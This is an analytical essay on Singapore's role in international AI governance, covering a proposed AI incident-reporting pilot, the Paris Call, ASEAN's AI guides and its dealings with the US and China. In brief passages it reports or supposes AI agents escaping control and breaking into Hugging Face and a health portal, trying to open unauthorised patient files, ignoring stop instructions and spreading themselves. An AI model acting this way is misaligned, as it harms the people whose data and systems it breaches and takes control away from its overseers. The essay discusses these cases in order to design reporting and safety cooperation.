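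However, the analogy with trade pacts is weakest when major powers stay out. Members of a trade pact still benefit from lower tariffs with one another if the largest economy doesn't join, but members of an AI safety pact are much less protected by one another's promises if the dangerous model comes from outside, because an accident in California or Hangzhou could still harm them.

They could use their buying power. If members agreed that hospitals, banks and ministries could use only models that independent evaluators had examined, foreign developers would have a commercial reason to allow the examination. This would work best if the EU took part, since few companies would give up the EU market. It would do little about models that companies are still testing, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face.

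Rules on AI might also spread as customary law, as some rules of the sea have. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which negotiators concluded under the presidency of Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, but it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. In the same speech, Balakrishnan relied on customary law to argue that the right of passage through straits binds every state, including those that have not joined the convention. But customary law usually grows out of long and consistent practice by states, and governments have been testing frontier models for about three years, compared with centuries of shipping through straits.

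The objection therefore shows that a convention without the United States and China could not control frontier AI, but it is weaker against one that helps other countries test the AI they buy, report failures and prepare for accidents. Balakrishnan seemed to accept much of this when he called the relationship between the United States and China the most critical one, both for the two countries and for the rest of the world.

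### How would the incident-reporting pilot work?

Stubb and Støre invited the Call's supporters to an online meeting on 28 October, which 22 countries and the European Commission attended. Wong argued for starting with small groups of countries from different regions, each developing a particular tool. He preferred this practical approach to an "elaborate new international architecture". The emphasis had shifted from talk of a treaty a month earlier, although Balakrishnan had already named incident reporting as one place to begin.

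CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* gives the steps in Wong's plan:

1. Interested countries and other parties agree on categories of incident and on what information to share about each one.
2. They work out how to collect and exchange the information securely.
3. They run the pilot to see what works and where the practical difficulties are.
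4. If it builds enough confidence, they consider a wider framework.

Participation would be voluntary. Wong's most original suggestion was to include near misses that users notice. He said that governments get most of what they know about the safety of frontier models from the developers, but that the businesses and public bodies that use the models also see failures. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these failures if nobody is harmed.

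Suppose an AI agent at a Singapore hospital tries to open patient files it has no permission to see, and the hospital's access controls stop it. No data has leaked, so the hospital may fix the settings and tell nobody. In the pilot, the hospital could report an attempt at unauthorised access and name the model and the type of task. Singapore could remove anything confidential and pass the report on. A Finnish bank with an agent built on the same model could then check its own controls before its agent tried something similar.

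Wong modelled his plan on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, but it still lacks two of aviation's features. First, an international treaty requires states to investigate serious accidents, so voluntary reports of near misses supplement a compulsory system. Second, the best-known voluntary scheme, in the United States, protects the people who report. Pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them, and the regulator waives some penalties for those who do. A hospital reporting a near miss with AI would want to know whether a patient's lawyer could obtain the report.

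Incidents will also be hard to categorize consistently. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, one country might record a loss of control and another a software fault. Participants would also have to decide how quickly to share a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, since a detailed warning could help attackers. Totals would be hard to compare across countries, because the country with the most reports might have the most dangerous systems or just hospitals that report more diligently.

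User reports would also miss some of the worst cases. Australia's government could not have reported the break-in at its health data portal in June, because it did not know about it for three months. The pilot's members would have learned of that incident early only if OpenAI had taken part and told them. Wong's phrase "interested parties" could include companies, and adding them would probably help the pilot more than adding countries.

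There is little public sign of progress so far. The Norwegian government's *Office of the Prime Minister* page lists a joint statement by Støre and Stubb, dated 28 October, on how to follow up the Call. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* names no partner countries, host organisation or starting date for the pilot. The plan can build on existing reporting under a code of conduct that began with the G7. At the New Delhi summit, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the code. Those reports describe how organisations manage AI risks in general, so they would complement a system for reporting individual incidents.

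### Did Singapore sign the Paris Call?

Singapore was not among the first signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), a Turkish report based on an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of six countries as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four non-profits also signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also counts Japan as a supporter, but the Canadian prime minister's office does not list it. One of the ten companies, Sakana AI, is Japanese.

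Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out a "common responsibility" for governments and companies to make advanced AI safe and widely available. They promise to develop a shared way to evaluate models and manage risks, hold everyone involved in AI accountable, and share information through early-warning systems. They also plan a public collection of standardized risk assessments, which would let a hospital or bank compare models from different developers. Governments also agree to work on laws that give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

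Critics doubt that the promises will change much. The French group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signers accept outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". His criticism applies equally to Wong's pilot, which would also be voluntary.

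Singapore's absence is weak evidence that it disagreed with the text. Of the 20 countries that first signed the Call for Control, only five also signed the Paris Call at its launch, and Germany, Australia and Spain were among those that did not. Singapore may have had doubts about the planned laws on large-scale damage, since its ministry was still considering whether existing liability law was enough. It may also not have been invited, or may have had too little time to study the text.

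Singapore's absence from the Paris Call could still lead to duplicate reporting. The signers want early warnings of serious cyber incidents and failures of control, which overlaps with what Wong proposed 12 days earlier. If both plans go ahead separately, a developer could have to report the same incident in two formats, and some would not bother with the smaller scheme. Wong urged governments to build on existing efforts and avoid duplication. The Paris Call remains open to new signers. If Singapore joined, it could propose its incident categories directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which hold much of the information the pilot would need.

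## How does Singapore work with South-East Asian neighbours and other small states?

Singapore works with its neighbours through ASEAN, and with small states further away through the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations. Among these countries, it writes the first draft more often than it did at the AI summits, where it mostly signed texts that larger countries had drafted.

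ASEAN dates from 1967 and has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). They include a wealthy city-state, several large middle-income economies and some of Asia's poorest countries. ASEAN's charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so ministers normally look for a text that no member opposes instead of voting. One reluctant government can delay or weaken a proposal. ASEAN also has no equivalent of the European Commission, which can fine companies and take member states to court. On AI, members have found it easiest to agree on guidance that each country can apply in its own way.

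Digital ministers oversee this work, and officials carry it out in a Working Group on AI Governance. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) put the group in charge of bringing members' AI policies closer together and of joint work on safety. In a statement on its October 2025 summit with the United States, ASEAN (2025) welcomed engagement by American officials and companies through the group.

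### What the ASEAN guide took from Singapore

The working group grew out of a recommendation in the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which digital ministers adopted at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. Singapore had led the drafting. ASEAN's secretary-general called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). The guide is voluntary, covers traditional AI and sets out seven principles, all of which have counterparts in the 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework.

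| ASEAN principle | What it asks for | Where the idea appears in Singapore's 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when a product uses AI and how it reaches decisions | First guiding principle |
| Fairness and equity | Prevent discriminatory results | First guiding principle |
| Security and safety | Assess risks and protect the system from attack | Second guiding principle, on well-being and safety |
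| Human-centricity | Design AI to benefit people and respect their values | Second guiding principle |
| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data and check data quality | Advice on data, under operations management |
| Accountability and integrity | Make specific people answer for the system | Internal governance |
| Robustness and reliability | Make the system cope with errors and unexpected inputs | Advice on testing models, under operations management |

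The practical advice is even closer to the original. The guide keeps all four of Singapore's areas of practice, including the method for choosing a level of human involvement. A lender in Jakarta that follows it will decide how closely people should supervise its loan decisions in much the same way as a lender in Singapore. A company with offices in both cities can therefore use one set of internal procedures.

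The guide also keeps weaknesses of the 2020 edition, such as leaving each firm to judge harm for itself. ASEAN mainly added advice to governments, such as training workers and funding research.

In January 2025, ASEAN ministers approved an extension of the organisation's AI governance guide to cover generative AI. It reuses the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, from accountability to AI for public good. The approval came only eight months after Singapore published that framework, which is quick for an organisation that needs every member's agreement. The text was already written and placed no obligation on anyone, which helps explain the speed.

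*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites ASEAN as one of the regional bodies developing their own approaches to AI, in a field where Western governments and companies usually set the terms. ASEAN's guide is only partly regional, because every member government accepted it but much of its content comes from Singapore, an unusually rich member. Members with few AI specialists gained a usable text without having to write one, but they also had less occasion to ask whether a framework for Singapore's banks and multinationals suited a country of small farms and family shops.

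### The AI Safety Network is behind schedule

Malaysia, rather than Singapore, led ASEAN's next step, the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network. As ASEAN chair in 2025, Malaysia made the network one of its priority economic projects, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). On 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders in Kuala Lumpur adopted a declaration on establishing it. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network's job as pooling expertise, guiding policy, promoting good practice and working with universities, companies and civil society.

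The network has been slow to take shape. Two days after the declaration, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said its headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In January 2026 he was still describing what the network would do, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). In July, nine months after the declaration, Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network but said it "will be formally established within this year".

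The Hanoi declaration also limits the network to a supporting role and leaves the working group in the lead. This could suit Singapore, since the digital ministers who oversee the working group have already approved two texts based on Singapore's frameworks. But it also leaves ASEAN with two bodies doing much the same work, and members with few AI officials may struggle to staff both.

On 17 November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership at a summit in Manila, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). Japan's safety institute has already run joint tests with Singapore's, so the partnership could give South-East Asia technical help before the region's own network is ready.

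### Should the region begin with the harms it can see?

On the panel in New Delhi in February 2026 where she compared AI with aviation, Teo said that ASEAN cooperation should first address the "near and present dangers" that every government is already dealing with.

Teo gave two examples. The first was harmful images made with AI. She said almost every policymaker she meets is very upset at having to answer constituents' complaints about them. Officials could help by working out whether watermarks or other labels would do any good. The second example was cybersecurity. Attackers use AI, and AI systems can themselves be attacked, a danger that Teo thought even fewer people had in mind. She hoped ASEAN members could make progress on using AI for defence.

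Her reasoning is political. If talks begin with dangers that sound theoretical, ministers may lose interest before they have built the foundations of cooperation. Tests and tools for a familiar problem give them a reason to keep meeting, even if the tools are imperfect. At another session that day, Gobind also pointed to online fraud, scams and deepfakes as the immediate risks to vulnerable people across the region, according to Digital Watch.

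The counterargument is that some harms are too serious to wait for. Yoshua Bengio said at the start of Teo's panel, before she spoke, that the world was heading into a future with many unknowns, some of them unimaginable a year earlier, and that governments should "collectively prepare for all plausible scenarios" (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said more bluntly at the later session that most of the world did not understand how dangerous the race to build superintelligence was. If he is right, ministers' present concerns are a poor guide to what they should prepare for.

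One of Teo's own examples supports this side. At the later session, she described the work needed to set safe distances between other aircraft and the Airbus A380, which leaves strong turbulence behind it. Officials needed extensive research and tests in different conditions, and turning the results into rules took a long time. A government that starts such work on AI only after an accident will be unprotected until the work is done.

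The two positions conflict less if the early work builds skills that governments will need later, and Teo's examples differ in how well they would do this. A regional agreement on abusive images would mostly concern labels and the duties of social media platforms. It would help victims, but officials would learn little from it about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or contain an agent that had escaped control. Cybersecurity is a better foundation. In October 2024, ASEAN launched a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore, through which members share information about threats. In May 2026, ASEAN (2026) reported progress in putting it into operation. With some changes, members could also use it to warn each other about an AI agent breaking into hospital computer systems.

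Officials can also study risks that don't interest their ministers. Gobind wanted institutions that would outlast the governments that created them and have the expertise to anticipate the next generation of technology. A small group in the safety network could follow research on loss of control while ministers discussed scams. Teo takes loss of control seriously in other settings. In May 2026, she told safety researchers in Singapore that cyberattacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg" and mentioned studies of agents that try to spread themselves at the expense of human safety. Her advice for ASEAN is therefore mainly about which risks to discuss first. Its weakness is that she did not say when ASEAN would discuss the severe ones.

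### What will Singapore do as chair?

Singapore can influence that order in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN for the first time since 2018. Its announced plans are mostly about using AI. Teo told a conference in Jakarta in June 2026 that Singapore would bring more small businesses, workers and governments together to use AI better, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). She also promised more investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training.

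Wong took over the chair's gavel in Manila on 17 November and announced the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships". CNA's *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links* (2026) reports that he urged members to use AI, in a speech largely about a single market, energy and trade.

These plans follow the direction ASEAN took under the Philippines' chairmanship. On 15 November, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. It covers affordable tools, internet access and training, and encourages members to strengthen voluntary governance frameworks under their own laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* (2026).

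ASEAN can agree on binding rules when its members expect to gain from them. On 14 November, ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which sets common rules for digital trade and data flows and provides for cooperation on AI. Kao describes it as legally binding, and Xinhua reports that it should take effect in early 2027, at the start of Singapore's year as chair. Wong said the real test would be implementation, and that businesses would need help to use the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore to seek expanded Asean trade ties as chair in 2027* (2026).

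Singapore has its own interest in these rules because, as a regional business hub with many data centres and head offices, it gains more than most countries when data crosses borders freely. In Jakarta, Teo argued that burdensome limits on moving data hold back small firms, and that few countries could realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Both points are reasonable, but a neighbour that wants to keep its citizens' data at home, or to build its own industry first, may disagree. Singapore will need that neighbour's consent, because the chair can shape the agenda but cannot outvote other members.

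### The Forum of Small States

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States in 1992 so that countries with little influence of their own at the UN could share information and coordinate. It now has 108 members, more than half of all UN member states. Most have fewer than 10 million people.

In September 2024, around the time of the UN's Summit of the Future, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI Playbook for Small States through the Forum of Small States' digital programme. IMDA prepared it with Rwanda's ministry for information technology. The playbook collects members' experience of developing AI, governing it and managing its effects on society. It imposes no obligations and proposes no common policy.

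This kind of collection is most useful to a government with very few specialists. Suppose a Pacific island's ministry has two people working on technology and wants a chatbot for its health service. They could look up how a country of similar size trained its staff or chose a supplier, instead of paying a consultant to start from nothing. American or European guidance may help less if it assumes a large regulator and a domestic AI industry. The launch does not show that any ministry has used the playbook this way. A national policy that credited it, or a joint purchase by several members, would be much better evidence.

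Singapore has also tried to connect small states with the scientific discussions it hosts. At the opening of the 2026 International Scientific Exchange, Teo said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to link the conference to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva seven weeks later. The link could bring researchers' findings to governments that had nobody at the conference, though Teo gave no details of how it would work. She also said smaller countries should not be "passive consumers" of technology from elsewhere.

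### Who uses the shared tools?

Companies across South-East Asia build applications with SEA-LION, an open-source language model that Singapore developed and trained on the region's languages. The model had been downloaded more than 200,000 times by June 2026, though this is only a rough measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and never release a product. SEA-LION meets a need in the region, because frontier developers give many of its languages little attention and safeguards can be weaker in these languages than in English.

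Banks provide the best sign that ASEAN's governance work matters to an industry. In November 2026, the region's banking associations agreed to develop a common baseline for AI governance, because differences between national rules could make it hard for a bank to use the same AI system in several countries. They will now write a plan setting out who does what and when, in line with the ASEAN working group, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). The associations expect to meet next in Singapore in November 2027, a month after MAS's first deadline for financial institutions to have their AI risk management ready. The MAS guidelines could then serve as a working model. No bank has yet changed how it tests a model because of the planned framework.

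Elsewhere in South-East Asia, people are using AI before they get guidance on it, and a regional guide for companies does little for students who lack training. *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, launched by the ASEAN Foundation in February 2026, found that digital maturity and institutional capacity vary among members. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports related research in which almost 90 per cent of students surveyed in Vietnam used generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training.

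### Where small states remain weak

Shared testing tools make small states better-informed customers. A ministry with a free test kit can find out that a chatbot gives bad answers in Khmer before the public does, but it cannot make a developer in California fix the model, explain how it works or delay its release.

Okolo and Raji show that AI development is concentrated in China and the United States. China holds about 70 per cent of the world's AI patents and the United States 14 per cent, and almost half of all data centres are American. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice, because other countries build on their products. Pooling resources helps smaller states only a little. ASEAN's first shared supercomputer, open to researchers from every member, delivers 4.2 petaflops, about as much as 60 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision typical of scientific computing.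 Frontier developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The machine is useful for research and for adapting small models to local languages, but the region will still depend on foreign suppliers.

Singapore is not a typical member of the group of small states it founded. It can pay for accredited testers and send officials to every summit. According to Okolo and Raji, only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so a government there may care more about affordable access than about how to audit an AI agent. Singapore can still speak with these countries on transparency and incident reports.

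The region's main source of bargaining power is its market of more than 660 million people. ASEAN members could use it to demand independent tests, as the members of an AI treaty might. But ASEAN decides by consensus, so a single government hoping to attract a developer's next data centre could veto the demand. When Indonesia and Malaysia wanted to stop the chatbot Grok from producing sexual images in early 2026, they blocked it under national powers, and the ASEAN guide gave them no way to act together.

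## How does Singapore cooperate on AI with both the United States and China?

Singapore has joined the AI grouping set up by the United States and is considering an invitation to the rival one set up by China. ASEAN has no common position on the two groupings, so each member deals with them on its own. Singapore also works with both governments on AI governance and hosts researchers from both countries. However, it cooperates more closely with Western governments than with China on safety testing, and its data centres need chips that the US government can withhold.

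### Close to both, in neither bloc

Singapore has a great deal to lose from a quarrel with either country. Since 2013, China has been Singapore's largest partner for trade in goods and Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor, according to MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024). About 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, has admitted that keeping the trust of both countries is not easy but refuses to take sides, according to a headline in 蕭's *丁薛祥訪新加坡晤黃循財 稱中方願深化AI等領域互利合作*.

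The other constant in Singapore's foreign policy is its reliance on international law. According to The Business Times, Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that a world in which size and coercion settle disputes is a clear danger to small countries. He added that such a world eventually harms strong states too, because force cannot secure supply chains or protect people from a pandemic. Singapore cannot compel a larger country to keep a promise, so it has more to gain than most from rules that apply to everyone.

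Teo applied this approach to AI in a parliamentary answer on 9 September 2026. She said that Singapore judges each initiative by its objectives, how it complements existing work, the interests Singapore shares with the other members, and Singapore's overall interests (MDDI, 2026). She saw little point in comparing initiatives directly. Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and Teo sits on a UN-linked AI commission with members from both countries.

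This approach means ministers don't have to defend each signature as a choice between the United States and China. It also makes it hard for others to predict what Singapore would refuse to sign.

### What has Singapore agreed with each side?

| Date | Partner | What came of it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and May 2025 | US standards agency (NIST) | Crosswalks between AI Verify and American guidance | Safety and trade |
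| June 2024 | China | First Digital Policy Dialogue, with a track on AI governance | Trade and governance |
| November 2024 | Britain | Memorandum of cooperation on AI safety | Safety |
| November 2024 | European Union | Arrangement on AI safety | Safety |
| December 2024 | Concordia AI and invited experts | Closed-door workshop on testing | Safety |
| September 2025 | China | Second Digital Policy Dialogue | Trade |
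| December 2025 | United States and five other countries | Pax Silica Declaration | Economic security and trade |
| November 2026 | United States | Agreement to work out continued access to advanced technology | Security and trade |
| November 2026 | China | Mapping of the two countries' AI frameworks | Safety and trade |

Singapore has safety agreements with Western partners, and the Singapore AISI also runs joint tests with them in the International Network. The British memorandum covers joint research and shared standards. The EU arrangement accompanies a wider digital partnership, which entered a new phase in December 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *EU-Singapore Digital Partnership enters new phase of cooperation* (2026).

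Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. A senior MDDI official attended its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where Singapore signed a non-binding declaration with Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States (MDDI, 2025). *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) described the signatories as Washington's most trusted partners in AI. The Philippines has since joined, and the group had 24 members by September 2026.

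The declaration is mostly about economic security. *Pax Silica Declaration* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) opens by calling a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the signatories also want to build trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Asia Society, 2026) notes the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" and says China is heavily implied to be the coercive party. MDDI's statement on the summit presents the declaration as a matter of investment, prosperity and AI for the public good, and does not mention China.

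### The chip rule of November 2026

Eleven months after that summit, the US Commerce Department put Singapore on a list of places from which advanced chips might be diverted to China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the department said presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Certain US-related parties are exempt, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

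Singapore belongs to the American grouping, Pax Silica, but still faces American suspicion. It is now subject to the same licence requirement as Malaysia and Indonesia, which belong to China's organisation.

The rule also covers remote use, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of smuggling chips into China. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later changes how it uses them.

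An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If a Singaporean data centre wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, it would need permission from the US government, even if the deal were legal in Singapore.

According to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against firms that use Singapore to get around them. He also said the government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore use AI chips.

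To put the scale of the problem in perspective, Wong also cited figures from 2025 showing that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but that only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. Most of the rest go to other countries without entering Singapore. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in that trade and was more concerned about the chips its own companies and data centres need.

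American officials carried out one such check in June 2025, when they inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company. American agencies are investigating whether the company illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about the purchase of servers.

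Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Teo said Singapore had received very little information from Super Micro, an American server maker, and had told its US counterparts this. She declined to guess at their reasons and asked people to judge the relationship as a whole.

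The tone was warmer by December, when Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* also quotes him as saying that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question", because officials also need to know who can use it from abroad. He said trustworthy buyers would keep their access to American technology, which is reassuring, but the United States still decides which buyers are trustworthy.

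### From talks with China to a shared map

Singapore's main official channel with China on AI is the Digital Policy Dialogue. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, and Chinese Premier Li Qiang agreed to create it in April 2023, and its first meeting was in Beijing on 27 June 2024. Tan Kiat How chairs it with Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration. Its two original topics were AI governance and the movement of commercial data across borders. The two sides agreed to promote "mutual learning" between their companies and research institutions and to understand each other's frameworks better, but they did not plan any joint tests.

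The second meeting, in Chongqing on 28 September 2025, focused on trade. MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025) describes AI mainly as a way to cut costs in logistics and cross-border transactions. Most of the other results were about data rules and digital trade documents.

The third meeting produced more on governance. The Straits Times' *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 the two governments announced they had finished a joint mapping of their AI frameworks. IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had compared the AI Verify Testing Framework with a Chinese industry standard for managing AI risks. The mapping could save companies that use both frameworks from repeating some checks, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI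 governance initiatives with China* (2026).

Singapore has mapped AI Verify, its AI testing framework, to both NIST's guidance and a Chinese standard. The Chinese mapping came three years after the first American one. Few other governments have a testing framework that officials have mapped to both countries' documents. In principle, a company could now trace a requirement from NIST's guidance through AI Verify to the Chinese standard, though the result would be rough because each match is approximate and the errors add up.

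When Wong met Li in Beijing on 21 November, they also discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety, according to Singapore's account. *China ready to accelerate FTA upgrade talks with Singapore* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI only as a field for closer cooperation, along with clean energy, connectivity and finance. Two days later the countries announced 29 agreements covering trade, finance, science and technology, and public health, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum* (2026). On this evidence, AI safety is a small part of a relationship that is mostly about business.

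On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation held a closed-door workshop in Singapore for more than 20 experts, who can speak more frankly than officials. They came from over six countries, and the rules prohibited attributing remarks to individual speakers. Concordia AI (2024) published a summary, noting that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

The summary describes formal testing standards as possibly premature and recommends that countries jointly develop open sets of tests. It also warns that harsh penalties for companies that report incidents could discourage reporting, and suggests rewards such as better ratings. The 2026 mapping is a more modest step than the recommended joint tests, since officials can compare two checklists without testing any AI.

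### Will Singapore join China's AI organisation?

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a formal intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, founded on 16 July 2026 with 29 members, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Its aims include coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and helping developing countries build their capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). It therefore covers more of AI governance than Pax Silica.

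Singapore did not sign the founding agreement. In September Teo confirmed that Singapore had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. She added that it was still hard to tell which standards bodies would become influential.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues that joining WAICO would give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organization does substantial work and operates independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy adds that Singapore could gain technology it cannot develop at home and rely less on the United States. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) reports both views, along with analysts' warnings that joining could bring American technology sanctions.

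Companies in Singapore can already download capable Chinese open-weights models without their government joining anything, which weakens Gomez's point about technology where models are concerned. Advanced chips are the hardest technology to replace, and Nvidia dominates that market.

Both powers have reportedly applied pressure. The South China Morning Post reported in August that Chinese officials had offered ASEAN countries "exclusive privileges" for backing the organisation early. Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to tell about a dozen countries that they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined the organisation. Countries could still belong to both groupings in September, as Kazakhstan did, but Singapore has more to lose than most if that changes.

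Singapore could also seek observer status instead of membership. WAICO's Council can grant this status to non-member states, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). As an observer, Singapore might be able to follow the work on standards without the political drawbacks of membership. It would probably have less influence over the resulting standards, though, and that influence is the main benefit that Chong identifies.

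### The theory of selective alignment

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) offers a theory of why a country like Singapore can have influence between two much larger rivals. She calls such countries "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone.

Tran argues that regulators have to rely on checks around an AI model, such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, because outsiders can see little inside it. Even developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep the details secret. She compares these checks with clinical trials, which let regulators approve a drug even when nobody fully understands how it works.

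If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a third country with credible institutions may be able to gain influence by certifying systems and translating between the two sets of rules.

The three countries Tran studies use this position differently. South Korea delays its commitments because its chip makers have factories in China and depend on American equipment. India tries to refocus the debate, for example on development. Singapore practises selective alignment, which means cooperating with rival powers issue by issue without joining either side overall.

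Tran breaks selective alignment into three parts. "Multi-homing" is working with several partners at once so that none can apply too much pressure. Task-specific partnerships are narrow agreements, such as those on cybersecurity or digital trade, that involve no broader loyalty. "Modular network positioning" means acting as a connector, bringing global standards to the region and regional concerns to global talks. She argues that Singapore can do all this with little difficulty because its strengths are in software, data rules and standards, which are easier to adapt to a new partner than a chip factory is.

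Tran does not claim that governments follow the strategy deliberately or that a central position automatically brings influence. She presents the three cases as an initial exploration.

### How well does the record fit?

Singapore's agreements are narrow and involve several partners, and none of those in the table requires Singapore to give up another. Working with one power did not prevent Singapore from working with the other, even during a dispute over chips. The best evidence comes from one week in November 2026, when Teo met the US official in charge of chip controls on the 17th, Wong discussed AI with Li on the 21st, and the dialogue with China announced its mapping on the 22nd. Helberg praised Singapore nine days later.

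Singapore's ties with the two countries are less balanced than the term "multi-homing" implies. The Singapore AISI has tested the same models as the United States, Britain and other members of the International Network and compared results with them, whereas officials from Singapore and China have compared documents. This is partly because China is not a member of the network, and Singapore does not decide who joins. But Singapore ran a separate two-country test with South Korea, and it could propose something similar to a Chinese institute. A small test of data leaks or of safeguards in Mandarin would reveal few secrets.

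Singapore's commercial AI ties also lean towards the United States. In May 2026 the government announced AI partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). China matters more for trade in goods, but a Singaporean bank can buy servers or furniture from another country more easily than it can replace the chips and models behind its AI.

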